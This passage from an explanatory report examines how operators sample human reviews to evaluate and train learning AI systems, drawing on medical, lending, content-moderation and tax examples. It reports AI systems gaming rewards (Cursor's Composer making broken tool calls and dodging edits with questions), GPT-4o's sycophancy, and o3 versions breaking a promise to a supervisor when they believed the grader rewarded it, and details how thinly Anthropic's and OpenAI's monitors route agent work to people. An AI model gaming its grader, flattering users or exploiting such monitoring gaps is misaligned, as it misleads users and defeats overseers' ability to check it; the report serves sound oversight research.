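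For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one of their methods put the best group size at 10,271, or 2.6% of the pregnancies, and another put it at 13,313. The two sizes gave almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large. The calculation used published figures and synthetic data in place of the original patient records. Under their simplest assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, just as the best number of random reviews grows with the square root of the retailer's volume.

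Corbin and colleagues apply the same idea to alerts. They trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common blood tests, then simulated an alert that tells the doctor not to order a test whose result is nearly certain. If the doctor follows the alert, the test never happens and the prediction never gets a label, so only the doubtful cases stay in the record. In the simulation, this made the models' AUROC, a measure of how well they rank abnormal results above normal ones, look up to 20% worse than it was, which could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that works.

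Their fix has three steps:

1. When the model would trigger an alert, the software withholds it with a fixed probability, such as 5%.
2. The doctor, who sees no alert, orders the test as usual, and the result supplies the label.
3. Each of these labels gets a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. Cases that would never have triggered an alert get a weight of 1.

The weighted estimates matched the true performance at every setting tried, but they varied more as the withholding rate fell. Corbin and colleagues considered using the tests that doctors order despite an alert, but rejected this because a doctor's reasons for ignoring an alert may not be in the record, which would make the weights wrong. The simulation tested only how to measure a fixed model, though labels gathered by withholding alerts could also be used to train one.

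Payment companies face the same choice, since they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about the payment company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding randomness to the live system, both to evaluate the current model and to produce unbiased training data for the next one. If the refund monitor blocked every flagged payment, letting a random 5% through would release 500 a week, including about 100 failures that would cost $2,000 in total. The retailer can usually avoid this expense because reviewers can judge a blocked refund from its record. It would need to let some payments through only when the facts emerge later, such as when a customer promises to return the goods.

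### Exploring with a limit on losses

A lender must make some loans to find out who repays. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, try to limit the losses from this exploration in every round, whereas some earlier methods allow heavy losses at the start.

Their algorithm sorts applicants into a familiar region, where it has enough outcome data, and an unfamiliar one. It uses the trained model to decide on familiar applicants and caps approvals of unfamiliar ones at a percentage of the familiar approvals. If the model approves 1,000 familiar applicants and the cap is 5%, the lender can approve at most 50 unfamiliar ones. Even if all 50 default, the share of bad loans rises by only about five percentage points.

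The test used income data for about 251,000 Californians as a stand-in for lending. Each bad approval lost $500 and each good one gained $200, with a 15% limit on bad approvals.

| Method | Average revenue per round | Gap between Black and white applicants in the share of good applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration, four versions | $71,500 to $74,700 | 6 to 8 points |
| No deliberate exploration | $71,100 | 11 points |
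| Training on labels for everyone | $75,700 | 12 points |
| Three earlier exploration methods | −$17,200 to $44,900 | 2 to 12 points |

Exploring earned more revenue than not exploring, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On a second, much smaller dataset, two of the four versions earned less than the lender that didn't explore. The experiments show that limited exploration need not cost much, but they are weak evidence that it increases revenue.

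The design also assumes that conditions don't change. Once an applicant type counts as familiar, it always will. The exploration allowance that Keswani and colleagues used starts at 7.5% and reaches zero by round 32 of 40. For a refund agent that changes every week, the retailer would have to let old labels expire and keep the allowance above zero.

### Choosing which labels to train on

Operators also decide which of their stored labels go into each update. They are often inclined to concentrate on mistakes, but this failed badly at Pinterest. Pinterest's model scores posts for low quality, passes those with low scores and sends the rest to people. Reviewers see most of the posts sent to them but only an audit sample of those passed. Gao and colleagues retrained the model on different selections of past labels and measured what share of the bad posts each version would miss if it passed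 the lower-scoring half.

| Labels used for retraining, final month | Bad posts missed |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.6% |
| Cases where the model was unsure | 16.0% |
| Cases the model got wrong | 71.9% |

They attribute the collapse to overfitting on distorted labels. When the training set contains only the model's errors, every label contradicts the model's current prediction, so the model may simply have learned to reverse its predictions.

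A controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent cases did better than random selection. The software rejected any batch whose share of bad posts or spread of scores differed too much from live traffic, then added more representative cases. Over six months of simulated monthly updates, a model updated this way missed 13.3% of bad posts on average, compared with 17.7% with random selection and 21.7% without updates. These figures cover one kind of quality label at one company. This check also depends on the audits, because without them nobody could estimate what live traffic contains.

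Labels collected to choose between models can sometimes also help train a new one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested this with an image classifier trained on photographs and then given art, cartoons and sketches as well. For each batch of images, a controller called PORTAL chooses between several versions of the classifier. All versions make their predictions before any label arrives, so each label can be used to test every version. PORTAL requests labels for images where the predictions differ and stops when more labels couldn't change its choice. The same labels are then used to help train a new version for later batches.

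Every method in the comparison had 393 labels per stream of images. PORTAL needed 70.8, on average, to choose between versions, and drew the rest uniformly at random for training.

| How the method chose labels for its decisions | Labels used for decisions | Accuracy of the versions it deployed | Accuracy of the newly trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 393 | 65.91% | 73.03% |
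| Where versions disagreed | 393 | 70.29% | 72.98% |
| PORTAL | 70.8 | 72.64% | 73.03% |

The newly trained version was equally good in all three cases. PORTAL beat random labelling by almost seven points because it identified when to deploy that version, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn more from targeted labels. It suggests, though, that reusing a modest number of them needn't harm training when most of the other labels are random.

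The refund agent's operator could use each week's labels first to score the previous week's decisions and then to train the agent. The same reviews would serve both purposes, but the operator would still need new ones to evaluate the retrained agent.

Biased labels can make such a choice worse, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Let Δ be the better version's true advantage, b the bias that comes from which cases people label, σ the spread of the difference on a single case and m the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues approximate the chance of picking the worse version as

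Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a new refund agent is two percentage points better overall but one point worse on flagged claims, and staff compare the versions only on flagged claims. Then Δ + b is −0.01. If σ is 0.5, the retailer picks the worse version 58% of the time with 100 labels and 98% of the time with 10,000.

Old labels can be just as misleading. In a simulation where the right answers suddenly reversed, a controller that kept all its past evidence requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. When it reduced the weight of old evidence by 10% with every batch, accuracy recovered to 67.7%. The versions' predictions and the mix of cases stayed the same, so only new labels could reveal the change.

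## What a system learns from being judged

The retailer also has to decide how to use each label in training. Suppose the refund agent pays a claim for a damaged lamp, and a reviewer judges that the agent should have asked for a photograph first. The retailer can train the agent on the reviewer's correction, treat the judgement as a score, or leave the case out of training.

### Corrections, scores and discarded cases

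Suppose the agent had given paying a probability of 70%, refusing 20% and asking for evidence 10%.

| Use of the label | Direct effect of training | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Makes asking more likely | The right decision for claims like this one |
| Score | Makes paying less likely | That paying was wrong, but not what would have been right |
| Discarded | None | Nothing from this claim |

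Training on corrections is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A correction takes the reviewer more time than a verdict, but it gives the right answer. Scores suit reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A low score for paying would make the agent less likely to pay, but most of that probability would shift to refusing, its second choice, which is also wrong here. The agent would find the right answer only by trying it. Trying things might also lead it to good solutions that no reviewer would have written down, or to ways to score well that nobody intended.

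A system can learn the wrong thing from a score that looks reasonable. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, analysed a reward for how accurately a model had estimated its chance of being right. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and picks it, the reward is 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84. If it picks a wrong answer that it had given only 5%, the reward is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, because its low estimate was accurate. Under this reward, a wrong answer never earns less than the right one. In one run, the reward cut accuracy on one type of question from 63.6% to 11.1%.

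Discarding failures keeps the model from imitating bad actions, but it also removes the evidence that those actions were bad. Yuan tested this with a small language model that sorted customers' banking questions into categories. The training data were 5,000 of the model's own choices, each marked right or wrong.

| Training data | Accuracy compared with training on every correct answer |
|---|---|
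| Right and wrong choices, marked as such | 1.5 points lower |
| Right choices only | about 4 points lower |

In Yuan's study, training on scores worked nearly as well as training on corrections, as long as the failures were kept in the training data. Discarding them also made the model overconfident. In one pair of runs, the model trained only on successes was at least 95% confident on 916 of every 1,000 questions and got about 53 of those wrong. The model trained on both successes and failures was that confident on 743 and got about ten wrong. If an operator sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, they won't see these confident errors. Yuan simulated the feedback from known answers, so real feedback could give different results.

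Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often failed to remove the behaviour. They studied two unwanted behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For each, they found a small set of prompts where keeping the prompts but taking the answers from a different model removed the behaviour, while dropping the prompts from training did not. This is a reason to correct a bad example when possible, even if discarding it takes less work.

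### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows what scores can teach when a system learns from them several times a day. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the cycle:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. The company turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
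4. It tests the new version on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The five-hour cycle lets Cursor train each version mostly on its own behaviour. Data from older versions would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor uses real interactions because users are much harder to simulate than their computers.

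In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are user reactions, the same general kind of evidence used for the rewards. They show that users were happier with the results, but they are weaker evidence that the code was better.

#### Broken tool calls

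Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Simple arithmetic shows why this paid off. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and q is the chance of success. An honest attempt earns on average

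q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

A broken call is discarded and counts as zero. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call does better. Broken calls become more likely even though discarding them doesn't reward them directly, because the penalties make real attempts at hard tasks less likely and all the probabilities must add up to 100%.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in training as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task is never worse than making a broken call. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed this failure.

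#### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The incentive is the same as for broken calls, but this behaviour is harder to correct because a question is sometimes the right response. Penalising every question would have encouraged Composer to make edits even when the request was unclear.

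Nothing in the reward pushed Composer's rate of editing code back up, and the rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor caught the decline, which the reward could not reveal, by monitoring how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

Similarly, if staff judged only the refund agent's decisions to pay or refuse, asking for more evidence would never count as a failure, and the agent might start demanding photographs from honest customers. The retailer could track the share of claims that end in such a request and have staff judge the requests too.

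#### Users as reviewers

Cursor's users supplied these signals as they worked, so the company got far more judgements than it could have bought from hired reviewers. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done object, and their objections show the developer what to fix.

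This protection depends on users noticing the problem. In the experiment with coding agents described earlier, participants missed 61% of defects that passed every visible check. When a user keeps such code, the model gets positive feedback for it. Composer also gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too early to reflect defects that surface much later. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

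### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Users can also reward something that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

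OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and believes that the changes together weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a modest change in the mixture can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total, the flattering reply wins when

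6(1 − w) + 9w > 7(1 − w) + 5w,

which is true for any w above 20%. At 15% training favours honesty, and at 25% it favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI approved the model partly on the basis of a signal that had probably pushed it towards flattery.

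Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided that users' positive reactions outweighed these impressions. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not behaving as it should, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

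In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given seconds after a reply can't reflect what happens when someone follows the advice. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

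This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But the mechanism is plausible and would apply to refunds. If the retailer added customer ratings to its reviewers' labels, the agent would probably grant refunds more readily, because customers like getting money whether or not they are owed it.

### Learning to please the grader

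Composer and GPT-4o learned particular behaviours that scored well. A model could also learn something more general, which is to work out what its grader (the process that scores its output) will reward and do that, whatever its developers intended. Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which can be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

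Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for it by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The measure is

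grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite.

A model that ignores its grader and follows users or developers would have a negative gap.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then received a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

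| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could appear much more or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. The group also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other parties, the model's preferences changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient to any authority.

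The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had an average gap of 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original. A second account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in Kimi K2.5, whose training had instilled reward hacking less strongly.

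It is unclear how general the o3 result is. The tests covered mostly coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the finished product. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

If reward-seeking is common, review is less useful for both evaluating and correcting models. A good score no longer distinguishes a model with the right aims from one that behaves well because it expects the grader to reward it. Training against a fault may teach the model only that graders penalise the fault in that setting, so the model could behave differently where it expects no oversight.

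Christiano's counterfactual oversight is designed to make a system follow its reviewer's predicted judgement. It therefore depends on drawing cases for review unpredictably, so that the system can never expect to go without oversight.

#### Which training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as pleasing the grader.

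An earlier and simpler model, in *Physics of RL*, helps to explain the prediction. In each training environment, let p be the chance that the model reasons about how to earn reward, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its overall average is then

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Training increases p as long as s is greater than l, at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l). Suppose p is 0.1%, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. In a single environment, the pull towards reward-seeking is only about 0.0002, because the model almost never tries it. The pull towards better local skill is (1 − p) × l × (1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as strong. Local skill therefore catches up, and reward-seeking loses its advantage before it can spread.

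Now suppose there are 1,000 environments, and reward-seeking carries over fully from one to another while local skills don't carry over at all. The pulls towards reward-seeking add up to 0.2, so it now grows about as fast as each local skill. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to win when it was rarer at the start, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting rate. These results assume that reward-seeking has an advantage at first and transfers at least as well as other skills. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

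The refund agent trains on a narrow range of tasks, so this pressure may be weak. A company that trained one agent on refunds, sales and accounts would have more reason to worry. The company couldn't solve the problem by narrowing the training data, because the agent would then learn nothing about the cases left out.

### Reviews that train and reviews that measure

If the retailer trains on all of a week's labels, it has none left to test the new version before release. It therefore keeps the labels from some reviews, called held-out reviews, out of training. The retailer runs the new version on those old claims and compares its decisions with the labels.

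Corrections are especially useful for checking a new version of the system. Staff have to judge the new version's refusal separately if the label records only that paying was a failure. But if the label records that the agent should have asked for a photograph, software can check whether the new version asked for one.

Yuan used the last 10% of logged outcomes in this way, to decide when to stop training. In three runs with deliberately corrupted feedback, this kept the model from memorising the errors. For the retailer, with 1,500 weekly reviews of flagged actions and 500 of unflagged ones, holding out 10% would have these results:

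| Held out each week | Reviews | Failures among them, on average | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 30 | A failure rate of 20%, give or take 6 points |
| Unflagged | 50 | 0.05 | If all are acceptable, a rate probably below 6% |

The held-out flagged reviews give a rough but usable measurement, though holding them out removes a tenth of the agent's known failures from its training data. One week of held-out unflagged reviews shows almost nothing, but the retailer can store held-out claims and test every new version of the agent on all of them. If it held out half the unflagged reviews, it would have 2,500 after ten weeks. A version that handled all of these acceptably would have a failure rate of at most about 0.12% on similar claims, with 95% confidence. The stored claims would still not include new kinds of fraud, and some labels would go out of date when the policy changed.

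Held-out reviews also become a less reliable test the more they are used to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose the retailer tests ten candidate versions on 200 flagged claims and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all ten actually fail on 20% of such claims, and their results vary independently, the winner will appear to fail on only about 16%. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which narrows this gap, but the retailer should still confirm the winner's result on claims not used to choose it.

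#### Known failures left uncorrected

The main objection to held-out reviews is that a failure kept out of training stays uncorrected. Cursor fixed the broken tool calls by putting known failures back into training. The objection matters most for rare failures. If reviewers find 20 cases of the same mistake, they can hold out two and let the agent learn from the other 18. If they find only one, they have to choose between training on it and holding it out.

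Suppose one case reveals a fraud that the agent pays 100 times a week, at $20 each time. If the case's label is held out of training for four weeks, the fraud costs up to $8,000 that a correction might have prevented. If each label has a 10% chance of being held out, the average cost is up to $800 for each new fraud of this size.

The retailer can avoid most of that loss. It can block the fraud with a fixed rule, or have staff write new training examples of it and keep the original case for testing. The new examples should differ from the original in more than names and amounts, or the test will mostly measure what the system has memorized. The retailer can also move the original into training once reviewers find another case to replace it in the test.

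#### The same judges on new cases

Keeping cases out of training doesn't help if the agent has learned to satisfy the reviewers. Suppose the agent attaches a note to each decision, and training on approvals makes the notes more persuasive. The true failure rate among flagged actions stays at 20%, but the share of failures that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. The recorded failure rate then falls from 16% to 8%, so the agent seems to fail half as often. Fresh or held-out reviews by the same people, reading the same notes, would show the same false improvement.

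The evidence that training on human judgements teaches language models to mislead people is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines a well-known paper that reported this effect. The re-examination tested one setting and traces all the reward hacking in the simulation there to undisclosed features of the set-up that look like bugs. It didn't repeat the experiments with people, so the question remains open.

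The retailer can guard against the effect by auditing some actions with a different method and keeping the results out of training. An expert could decide each claim without seeing the agent's note, or wait for the returned parcel and open it. Even a small number of audits would help. If the expert re-examined 100 flagged actions that the regular reviewers had passed, about five would be failures at the reviewers' original sensitivity of 80%, and about 13 after it fell to 40%.

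## How much review is done and what rules require

Companies rarely publish how much of an AI system's work people review, and those that do count it in different ways. The most detailed figures are for the coding agents that AI companies run internally and for two medical pilots in Utah. The practice of sampling items that looked harmless is much older in law, content moderation and tax collection.

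### AI companies' internal agents

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, far more than its staff could watch. Pistillo and colleagues used figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI to estimate how much of their agents' work people read.

For OpenAI, they estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories went to a person for review. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task. The estimate rests on OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring, and Pistillo and colleagues don't show the arithmetic. For Anthropic, they do:

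1. Anthropic's AI monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand.
2. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million.
3. People read about 50 transcripts a week.
4. Fifty out of 50 to 100 million is 0.00005% to 0.0001%, or one transcript in every one to two million.

The result is no more accurate than the rounded figures used to calculate it, and it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues therefore use a more cautious figure in their summary, "less than 0.01%".

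OpenAI's range begins at 0.001%, the same rate Christiano used to illustrate counterfactual oversight, but in Christiano's scheme the cases are chosen at random. At both companies, AI monitors flag suspicious cases and people review some of them. Neither company's figures include a random sample of transcripts that look safe, so we can't tell from them how much the monitors miss.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how the company reviewed the work of its employees' AI agents. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands their agents produced, along with everything the agent had done earlier in the same task. A second model removed common false alarms, and software summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

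| Anthropic's internal agents | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per week | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Full transcripts that people read per week | about 20 | about 50 |
| Transcripts read per 10,000 flags | 20 | 5 |

Over six months, the number of flags grew tenfold, while the amount of reading grew two and a half times. More agents, wider monitoring or a lower threshold for flags could each explain the increase in flags. In August, Anthropic also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

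In Anthropic's tests on simulated attacks, the February monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks and nearly all the attacks in three smaller tests. But Anthropic had not run such tests on the filter that removes false alarms, and by August it had still not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human readers. An attack reaches a person only if every earlier step passes it on, so the whole process probably catches fewer attacks than the monitor alone.

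These percentages don't include other kinds of human oversight. In February, people at Anthropic still reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and many employees watched their agents work. Staff also audited a small subset of agent use, though the report doesn't explain how they chose it. Employees had to approve some commands, but Anthropic considered this a weak check because of approval fatigue.

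Reading 50 random transcripts a week would reveal little about rare sabotage. If all 50 were fine, up to 5.8% of the rest could still be bad, or about 2.9 million of 50 million. After a year of clean results, that limit would fall to about 0.12%, or 58,000 transcripts a week. Still, a sample this small could reveal a common fault that the monitors had missed.

People also need time to act on what they read. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a single incident could produce 5,000 flags. Reviewing them at 50 a week would take almost two years, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

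Operators can also search old records for failures that nobody noticed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which software marked 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer examination by Anthropic's own models. The search found a January incident only in August, and a learning system could go through many updates in that time.

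### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026 Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to let an AI system write new acne prescriptions. The state's Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from launch and stresses that the permission is no endorsement. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

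1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic since January 2026, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, instead describes review of 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random review of about 10%. That 10% is a standing share as defined here, because it includes renewals that look safe.

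The rule of three shows how much each stage can establish if physicians find no failures and never overlook one.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

A hundred cases reviewed without finding a mistake are enough to rule out frequent mistakes, but they are poor evidence about rare ones. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction that a physician would have foreseen, the first 500 reviews would have only a 5% chance of including such a patient. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from bad decisions, including rare ones that 500 reviews would probably miss.

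The table also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones, but people who sign up in the first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who come later. For Doctronic, it matters whether the 250 cases are the total or the number for each drug class, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug. If either company updated its system partway through, physicians would learn less about the new version from the earlier cases.

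Once Nolla reaches its last stage, the value of review depends on how physicians draw the weekly sample and how large it is. Reviewing ten random cases a week would add at most 520 reviews over the whole year, about as many as the first two stages together. Doctronic's review covers 10% of cases, so the number reviewed grows with its volume. If its AI kept making the same mistake, ten patients on average would receive a faulty decision before a physician reviewed one.

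The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report to the state every month how often physicians agreed with the AI, with separate figures for renewals the AI granted and renewals it refused. The separate figures help because an overall agreement rate might hide wrongly granted renewals, which can harm patients. Doctronic must also send the state excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases.

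The first stage can last for months. When Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in April, in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still reviewing every refill. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with the AI in most cases over the first five months. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right if they see its recommendation before deciding for themselves.

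### Older practices that sample the harmless pile

#### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. When there are millions of documents to search, lawyers often use software to predict which are relevant and leave the rest unread. To check whether the software missed any, they read a random sample of the unread documents and count the relevant ones, a procedure called an elusion test.

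In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a 2012 case with about three million documents, the approved plan called for lawyers to check a final sample of 2,399 documents that the software had judged irrelevant. The margin of error for a sample that size is largest when half the documents are relevant, at two percentage points with 95% confidence, and much smaller when few are. If lawyers found no relevant documents in the sample, they could rule out a rate above about 0.125%, but a set of three million could still contain up to about 3,750 relevant documents.

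A 2018 court order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation set out a more careful test. An expert reviews 3,000 documents:

- 500 that human reviewers marked as relevant
- 500 that human reviewers marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody had read them

The expert doesn't know which group a document came from or how anyone judged it before. The test therefore measures the software's misses and the human reviewers' mistakes together. The refund agent's operator could use almost the same test by mixing flagged decisions, decisions reviewers had passed and decisions nobody had reviewed.

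A discarded pile with a low failure rate can still contain a large share of all failures, as it does for the refund agent. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, another case from 2012, sampling suggested that about 2.9% of the discarded documents were relevant. The pile held more than a million documents, so by that estimate the software had missed nearly a fifth of all the relevant ones.

#### Harmful posts that people still see

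Social media companies can count the harmful posts they remove, but that count leaves out the ones that stay up. Meta therefore samples views of Facebook content, has reviewers judge what people saw, and calculates the share of views that were of rule-breaking content, which it calls prevalence. For hate speech, it reported 10 to 11 views in every 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 and about three a year later. YouTube publishes a similar measure, which was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 in the last quarter of 2020.

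At a prevalence of 0.03%, reviewers must judge 10,000 random views to find about three violations. For some categories, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely and corrects for this in its estimate, as the retailer does with its weights. For the rarest kinds of content, it reports only an upper limit, because the sample contains too few cases to estimate a rate.

Sampling views instead of posts gives more weight to posts that many people saw. The retailer could similarly sample dollars instead of decisions, so that a $500 refund was ten times as likely to come up as a $50 one. This would help if the agent mishandled only expensive claims, which a sample of decisions might easily miss. However, a sample of dollars paid would miss any large claim that the agent wrongly refused, so the retailer would have to sample dollars claimed.

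The companies produce these prevalence figures themselves, using reviewers who apply company rules. A drop can mean less harmful content, a narrower rule or more lenient reviewers.

#### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the tax returns it audits because something about them looks wrong, but it also audits some at random. For several years starting with tax year 2006, its National Research Program selected about 13,000 to 14,000 individual returns a year, or roughly one in 10,000. The IRS gave some kinds of return a higher chance of selection and weighted the results to correct for this.

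These audits show which kinds of income people fail to report. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that taxpayers left out about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as that of many small businesses. The IRS raises its estimates to account for income that auditors miss, much as the retailer has to correct for failures that reviewers miss.

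The IRS also uses random audits to update the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. In 1995 it cancelled a planned round after objections to the cost and the burden on taxpayers, many of whom had done nothing wrong. It did not run a comparable programme until it examined returns for 2001, and in the meantime it kept choosing audits with formulas based on returns from 1988. A monitor for a learning system would become outdated much faster if the system changed every week.

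Reviewing a refund decision puts no such burden on the customer, as long as staff can judge it from the record.

### What the rules ask for

#### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Three of the Act's articles directly concern systems that learn after release.

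Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't set the share of outputs that people must check, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, which amounts to a review rate of 100%, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

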